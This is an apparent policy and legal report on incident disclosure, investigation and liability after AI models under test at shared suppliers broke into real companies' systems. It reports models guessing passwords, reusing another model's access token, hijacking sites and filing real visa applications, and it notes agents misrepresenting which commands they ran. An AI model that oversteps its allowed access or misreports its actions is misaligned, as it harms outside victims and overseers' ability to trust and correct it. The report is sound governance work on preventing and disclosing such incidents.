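A supplier can avoid much of the conflict between confidentiality and disclosure by reporting the fault without naming the client. Irregular could have told every client, and the public, that an environment had been open to the internet between certain dates and that models from four developers had used the connection. This would still have put Google's privacy at risk, since there are few frontier developers and journalists would soon have asked Google. But the public's interest in knowing how far the failure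 reached outweighed Google's wish for privacy.

Google said it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini had already guessed a password and entered a real company's system, so at least one safeguard had failed. Google did take the more urgent steps of making sure the three companies knew and notifying authorities, though it didn't say which ones. The fault was public by September, so Google's silence hid the extent of the problem more than its cause.

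A developer also has selfish reasons to stay quiet about an incident, including the risk of a criminal investigation. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, who said that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate. Whether prosecutors must investigate depends on the country.

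OpenAI, like Google, confirmed a case after a journalist had found it. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, an incident OpenAI had chosen not to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum.

### A procedure for shared suppliers

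In August, OpenAI promised clearer processes for notifying others and escalating incidents. The procedure below is a recommendation based on the 2026 cases. Its deadlines are judgement calls and would apply alongside any legal deadlines.

| Level | What happened | Developer told | Other clients told | Victims told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fault, such as an open connection, that no model used | Within 24 hours | Within 48 hours | No victims | Yearly count |
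| 2 | A model used outside systems without breaking in, for example by opening accounts | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Yearly count |
| 3 | A model broke into a real system or tried to deceive a real person | Within 4 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours of the firm identifying them | Within 14 days |

The level should depend on what the model did. It shouldn't matter whether the model thought it was in a simulation, used a simple technique or stopped by itself, because none of that changes what the victim has to repair. Google's three break-ins would all have been level 3.

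By these standards, Anthropic and OpenAI made their first public statements quickly enough, and Google made its statement about five weeks late. UK AISI would have missed the deadline for telling OpenAI, and Irregular, which took two days, would have narrowly missed it too.

1. **Name the contacts before the test.** Each firm should have a named person and a deputy whom the others can reach at any hour, with the authority to stop a test. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and told Irregular and the victims on the Monday. It may have needed that time to work out who owned the systems, but a contact who worked weekends could at least have warned Irregular.

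2. **Keep a record of every run.** A column in SC Media recommends that each evaluation leave a "receipt". In ordinary software work, such a record shows which version ran, with which settings, who approved it and what changed. With these records, a supplier that discovers a fault in October can look up which clients' runs it affected in May, without reading a single transcript.

3. **Start the clock at the first suspicion.** Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, a day before it had identified the three incidents. Both firms should also suspend routine deletion at that point and copy their logs to storage that the staff involved can't alter. The supplier usually has the network records, and the developer has the model's prompts and answers, so each needs to preserve its own part.

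4. **Warn the other clients about the fault.** The warning should describe the fault and the dates, and list any outside addresses that models contacted, so that each client can search its own transcripts. It doesn't need to name the client that found the problem.

5. **Give each victim one contact.** Models from several developers attacked the same site at Irregular, so its owner could have received several notices, or none if each firm assumed that another had written. The supplier should keep a single list of victims and assign each one to a firm. The notice should say when the model got in, what it read or changed, and which passwords to replace. The firm should also contact any platform the model used. At UK AISI, for example, GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with the institute to notify users, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

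6. **Publish one account.** The supplier and its clients should agree on a single report with the number of runs, victims and developers, the dates, and the known harm. If a client isn't ready by the deadline, the report should appear anyway and count that client without naming it. Otherwise the slowest client decides when everyone else learns of the problem.

A 14-day limit will sometimes expire before a victim has repaired its system. The firms can still publish if they withhold anything that identifies the victim. Anthropic did this in July, before it had reached one of the three organisations.

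### Sharing transcripts

A transcript is the best evidence of what a model did, but it is difficult to share because it may contain an unreleased model's reasoning, working attack code, a victim's passwords and the design of the supplier's exercise. Irregular's proposal to settle the terms for sharing in advance makes sense, because lawyers are unlikely to agree on them quickly during an incident.

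Anthropic has published a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded its package, but said in July that it couldn't yet release the other transcripts without endangering the affected organisations. Most recipients don't need a full transcript. The split below is a suggestion.

| Recipient | What it should get | What the firms can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the model | Everything from its own runs, including the supplier's network logs | Other developers' runs |
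| Other clients | The fault, the dates and the outside addresses contacted | Transcripts and clients' names |
| A victim | Every action on its systems, with times, and any data taken | The rest of the run |
| An independent investigator | All affected runs, from every client | Only categories agreed in advance |
| The public | A joint account, and redacted transcripts once victims are safe | Passwords, personal data and usable attack code |

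The investigator needs every client's runs because one developer's transcripts may not be enough to explain what happened. When GPT-5.6 Sol reused another model's access token at UK AISI, OpenAI could see its own model pick up the token, but only the other developer's transcripts would show how the token got there.

If a firm automatically redacts every address and password from a transcript, a victim may be unable to match the transcript to its own logs. The victim should therefore receive its own details unredacted, over a secure channel.

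### METR's independent investigation

Anthropic has gone further than Irregular's other clients in allowing an outside investigation. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it announced that it had signed an agreement with METR covering all four of its incidents. The two organisations can extend the eight-week agreement if both agree, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

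METR has access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which addresses weaknesses in Anthropic's own review. An investigator who saw only the transcripts Anthropic selected could have missed the same set that Anthropic's first search missed. Staff are free to share confidential information with METR, and may be able to say whether Anthropic and Irregular ever agreed in writing that the tests would be sealed, which the transcripts are unlikely to show.

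It is less clear whether METR can run the models itself. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review that included "sampling access to the relevant models". METR would need that access to repeat experiments such as restarting Mythos 5 partway through its run with different evidence. Anthropic's September summary of the agreement mentions transcripts and staff but not sampling access. It also doesn't say who decides what METR can publish.

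As of early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published any findings. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. The two organisations may have started later or extended the agreement, or METR may have finished but not yet published. Six METR employees have also worked inside Anthropic since October under a separate arrangement.

The investigation covers only one of Irregular's four known affected clients. OpenAI, Meta and Google do not appear to have commissioned comparable reviews of their own cases. It is unclear whether METR can question Irregular's staff or read its network logs. UK AISI said in August that it also intended to work with METR on an independent review, but the two had not settled its scope.

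A single investigator with access to Irregular and all four developers could find out how many companies the models broke into and whether one missing network block explains every case. METR probably can't answer either question from Anthropic's records alone. Developers that share a testing firm should therefore name a joint investigator in their contracts and require the firm to open its records to that investigator after any level 3 incident.

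## What the law demands of developers and their suppliers

AI safety laws place duties on the developer, which keeps them even when it hires a supplier. Most of these laws give regulators no direct power over the supplier, so a regulator that wanted to know why Irregular's test network was open would usually have to ask Irregular's clients. Older, more general laws on personal data, consumer protection and hacking do apply to suppliers directly.

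| Regime | Does the developer stay responsible for outsourced work? | Can the authority reach the supplier directly? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Mostly no; the main powers are over the company that provides the model |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No, unless the supplier also develops frontier models |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for reporting incidents | Unclear for the auditors it requires |
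| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Yes, for personal data it controls | Yes |
| US consumer-protection law | Yes, for its own unfair or deceptive conduct | Yes |
| Computer-misuse laws | Only if its own people had the required intent | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU financial regulation (DORA) | The bank stays responsible | Yes, if the authorities designate the supplier as critical |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

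The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has this risk. The provider, meaning the company that puts such a model on the EU market, must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure both the model and the machines it runs on.

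A provider that rents its machines therefore needs a contract that lets it meet the security duty. The European Commission can require the provider to hand over documents and give access to the model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The Commission has no comparable power to inspect a testing or labelling firm that provides no model of its own.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. It requires background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. These checks would cover an engineer at a cloud host, but probably not most of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, who could talk to a model but not access its weights. Signatories must also guard against insider threats and commission independent security reviews.

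The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code puts no direct obligations on an outside firm that assesses a developer's controls. The signatory must choose the assessor and report the results to its board.

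| | EU AI Act, with the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | More than 10²⁶; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same figures |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
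| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. If Anthropic's first three incidents counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, its report was due by 29 July, five days after the company identified them.

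Whether the Act covers these tests is less certain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that a sealed test of an unreleased model is exempt. No court has decided whether the exemption still applies once the model reaches a real company.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research institute. GovAI criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation after such a report.

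### California, New York and Illinois

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define them identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury.

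The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Irregular break-ins probably fall outside all four. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the models got out through connections that were already open, without having to deceive their developers. The Hugging Face case comes closer to qualifying. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought each part of the deception test was uncertain. In August, METR's assessment found that agents had sometimes made it look as if they had run different commands. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reported that this happened in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The finding strengthens the case for deception but not for a higher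 risk of catastrophe. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report before anyone is harmed, whenever an event reveals an unexpected capability or a security failure. A developer could send a short notice immediately and a full report later. This would suit outsourced tests, because a supplier can report an open connection within hours but may need weeks to explain it.

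The state deadlines may also depend on whether a developer "knows" what its supplier knows, which no court has settled. Courts often treat an agent's knowledge as its client's. If a New York court did so here, a supplier that took the full 48 hours allowed by OpenAI's general terms to notify OpenAI would leave it only 24 of the 72 hours to report. A developer can avoid the problem by requiring notice within a few hours.

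SB 53 requires disclosure of outside testing more than it requires the testing itself. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how they secure unreleased model weights. When they release a model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition can make a developer answerable for what happens on a supplier's platform. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed manual vetting as a protection, but that vetting had not covered its contract workers. Anthropic had not yet discovered the gap when it published the report, which supports good faith, but someone could still dispute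 whether it was reasonable not to check.

Illinois goes further on audits and will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Outside evaluators now depend mostly on contracts for their access, so a legal requirement should strengthen their position. Tam also advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties.

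Two California bills would instead have given the state some direct power over assessors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, as it stood in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state before doing audits that state law requires, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill is among the state laws that Tam highlights, so developers would need to check the status and current text of both before relying on them.

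### Whistleblower protection for contract workers

SB 53 protects a developer's employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the authorities. It doesn't cover a supplier's staff, such as a worker at a labelling firm who noticed that the biological classifiers weren't running, or an engineer at Irregular who found an open network.

California's general whistleblower law would help some of these workers. It forbids employers to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But it mainly restrains the worker's own employer, so a developer could still ask the labelling firm to take the worker off the project. Many of these workers are also independent contractors, whom the law generally doesn't protect.

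Contract workers have better protection elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower rules of its own, but the state's labour law protects individual independent contractors as well as employees. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Connecticut has also adopted internal reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Tam.

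Confidentiality terms can discourage reports even where the law protects them. OpenAI's professional-services terms, for example, restrict what a supplier may tell regulators about an incident. A developer can state in the contract that workers may report a danger to an authority despite any confidentiality clause, and promise not to ask for the removal of anyone who does so honestly.

### Who pays when a model breaks into a stranger's system

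No known court ruling has decided who is liable when a model under test breaks into the systems of an uninvolved company. In the United States, the company would most likely sue for negligence. It would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates.

Some security experts think the second point is easy to prove. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told Bloomberg's Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches were "negligence at this point". Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes, though neither expert was giving a legal opinion.

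The evidence against Irregular is strong, because it built the environments, meant to seal them but left them open. Anthropic's admissions about its prompts, its abort command and the unchecked network would also help a claimant against Anthropic. Anthropic describes its models' behaviour as "reckless", but a court would ask whether people at Anthropic had been careless or reckless.

Proving a loss may be harder, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases and Google says Gemini caused no harm.

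A company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. OpenAI and Google could rely on this rule more easily than Anthropic, which supplied its own prompts and control software. But a client can still be liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing a supplier without checking it. Courts also make exceptions for unusually dangerous work, such as blasting. No court has decided whether running a hacking model with its safeguards off counts as such work.

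Claimants will probably find later cases easier to win, because the danger is now easier to foresee. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim that it couldn't have known of the danger. Most of the known break-ins from Irregular's environments happened before OpenAI's disclosure in July, but a developer that left a test network unchecked in December would have a much weaker excuse.

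A stricter rule would make the developer pay whether or not it was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this as a core dispute and adds that a court can divide responsibility among several firms. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

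How a court divides the loss matters most when the supplier is small. Suppose a victim loses $2 million, and a court finds the testing firm 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The testing firm's share is $1.2 million, but it can pay only $500,000.

| Rule on shared fault | Testing firm pays | Developer pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $0.5 million of the $1.2 million it owes | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
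| The victim can collect everything from either | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |

American states differ on which rule applies. An indemnity is a promise by one firm to cover another's losses. It settles which firm ultimately bears the cost, but doesn't change what the victim can claim. If Irregular had promised to cover all of Anthropic's losses, a victim could still sue Anthropic, which would then have to recover the money from a much smaller company. Any indemnities in the Irregular contracts are unpublished.

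### Computer-misuse law and intent

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that it would be a crime for a person to knowingly do what the models did. The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both prosecutions and lawsuits. Most of the CFAA offences that could apply to a break-in require that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove that someone who ran the test had that intent.

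Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think prosecutors have a plausible route to prosecution through an offence that applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage". The three lawyers argue that switching off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks could be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, which makes the offence harder to apply to a test that was supposed to be sealed.

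They cite two cases in support. In *United States v. Morris*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further instructions from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) also asks how OpenAI's experiment differs from the Morris worm, which also "escaped the lab".

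One difference is that Morris and Porsche intended the access, though not the damage. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic and Irregular intended neither the access nor the damage. The strongest case for intent might be the attacks on the company whose name matched the fictional target, since the testers told models to attack a company of that name. But they thought the company was invented, so they had no reason to think they needed anyone's permission.

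Intent can also change during a test. Just Security explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require the accused to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal. If staff learn that a model is inside a real company's systems and let it continue, the intrusion becomes much harder to defend as an accident. Senator Josh Hawley has accused OpenAI of continuing its tests after it detected rogue behaviour. METR's assessment, which he cites, didn't determine when OpenAI found out.

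A civil claim under the CFAA usually requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the cost of an investigation. Two investigators at $150 an hour would reach that figure in about 17 hours each. But the victim must also show a violation of the CFAA, which bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. A developer would probably argue that this bar covers claims over a faulty model or test environment.

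Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they switched off each safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. A careful record can rebut a charge of recklessness, though it can also prove that the company knew the risk.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order doesn't change the CFAA's intent requirement. As of August, no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models, according to Cohen and colleagues.

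The UK's Computer Misuse Act has a similar limit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Act's basic offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and sees a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system. A more serious offence covers recklessness about damage, but only if the person knew that what they were doing was unauthorised.

### The official inquiries

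On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make top executives testify. It also planned to send demands later to "third party AI organizations", which could include testing firms such as Irregular, though Curi did not name any.

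The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents directly from a supplier. Its main power is to act against unfair or deceptive business practices that affect consumers. That power applies more clearly to a misleading claim about a chatbot's safety than to a break-in at another business, although that business's customers may also be entitled to protection. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can seek an order, then penalties if the company breaks it.

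The congressional inquiries concern the Hugging Face break-in more than the tests at Irregular. On 9 September, Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to safety information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

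Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) expressed doubt that the congressional inquiries would lead to much. House members had asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, but OpenAI gave them only some of the logs, a week late. Hawley also asked about every time OpenAI's agents had compromised test environments or outside systems, so a full answer might cover the Irregular case as well.

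The White House has also made demands, but without a clear legal basis. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website because a practice form had failed to load. Anthropic reported this in October, and the president's Super Intelligence Force then announced that companies had to disclose and remedy such incidents. Its statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is now designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

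The task force isn't a regulator, and no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The voluntary accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines.

By November, the task force had turned from threats to incentives, recommending that agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that companies would be less afraid to report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. An agency can limit its own enforcement this way, but it can't take away a victim's right to sue. The recommendation also doesn't cancel the FTC's investigation.

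The Justice Department is still preparing for enforcement. It formed its own AI task force on 5 November and on 3 December announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasizes independent testing, ongoing monitoring and limits on what systems can do unsupervised. It also concerns companies that buy AI services, so a signed supplier contract alone may not satisfy a prosecutor.

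For now, AI companies largely decide "how, when, and what to report" (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, late November 2026).

### How financial regulators supervise suppliers

Banks faced this problem earlier because many of them rely on the same few technology firms. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank stays fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, whatever it outsources. Its contracts for important functions must include audit rights, help with incidents and a workable way to leave the supplier. European authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and supervise it directly.

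Designation works in four steps.

1. Banks and other financial firms give their supervisors a register of all their technology contracts.
2. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to look for suppliers whose failure would disrupt the financial system. They consider how many important firms depend on the supplier, for which functions, and how easily those firms could replace it.
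3. They notify a supplier they intend to designate, and it has six weeks to object.
4. One of the three authorities becomes its lead overseer.

The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. It can't order the supplier to follow them, but as a last resort national supervisors can make banks stop using the service. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with information requests or inspections, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for up to six months, or at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total.

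The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The main hosts of frontier models are therefore already under this kind of supervision, but its purpose is to keep banking services running, and the overseer has no mandate to check whether someone could steal a model's weights. American bank regulators have a comparable power to examine firms that perform services for banks.

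A similar rule for AI suppliers would have helped in the Irregular case. A supervisor with access to all of Irregular's network logs could have counted the break-ins itself and ordered a check of every test network once the first fault was discovered.

But DORA's test for a critical supplier would fit an evaluator badly, because it is based on what would happen if the supplier stopped working. If Irregular had closed for a month, some model releases might have been late. The danger came from tests that continued to run on a faulty network. An AI version of the test would have to measure how much harm a supplier could do to outsiders while operating.

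Close supervision is also expensive, and a small testing firm could afford it much less easily than Amazon. If the cost drove small evaluators out of business, developers would depend even more on the few that remained. An evaluator that answers to a government may find it harder to criticise that government's own AI projects. And a developer might check its supplier less carefully if it assumed that a supervisor was already checking it.

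DORA also builds on the power supervisors already had over banks. The EU's equivalent for AI is the Commission's AI Office, but the United States has no federal regulator with general authority over frontier developers. American lawmakers would have to create one, or give that authority to an existing agency, before a supervisor could tell a developer to stop using a supplier.

The case for direct supervision is strongest for cloud hosts because they are large, hard to replace and hold copies of the weights. A lighter rule for evaluators would probably achieve most of the benefit of direct supervision. A testing firm that runs models with their safeguards off could register with the authority, report any action outside a test's scope, and open its network records after an incident.

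### Suppliers and victims in other countries

Irregular works from Israel and the United States, some of OpenAI's support workers are in the Philippines, and a model can break into a computer in any country. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they sell a general-purpose model, but it doesn't require this of foreign testing firms. DORA is stricter, because a bank can't use a designated supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

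Data-protection law applies further down the supply chain. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for a developer must report a breach to the developer without undue delay, and regulators can fine the supplier itself. A supplier that subcontracts work stays liable to the developer for what the subcontractor does.

The GDPR can also impose duties on the victim of a breach. If a model copies user records from a company in France, that company normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. To judge that risk, the company needs to know what data the model copied.

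A European victim could usually rely on the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if the developer and the testing firm were both foreign. Collecting money from a company with no assets in Europe would be harder. The CFAA covers foreign computers that affect American commerce, so US prosecutors would not need an American victim, though they would still have to prove intent.

Australia may create an offence that wouldn't require prosecutors to prove that anyone meant to break in. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got access to data from the government agency Services Australia and three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider making it a crime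 to develop a model that does harm if the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It will also consider compulsory incident reports with fixed deadlines.

As Arnold and Llerena point out, Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with authorities outside the EU under an agreement. If several developers' models broke into companies on different continents from the same test environment, one authority could use such an agreement to warn the others before all the developers had made their own announcements.
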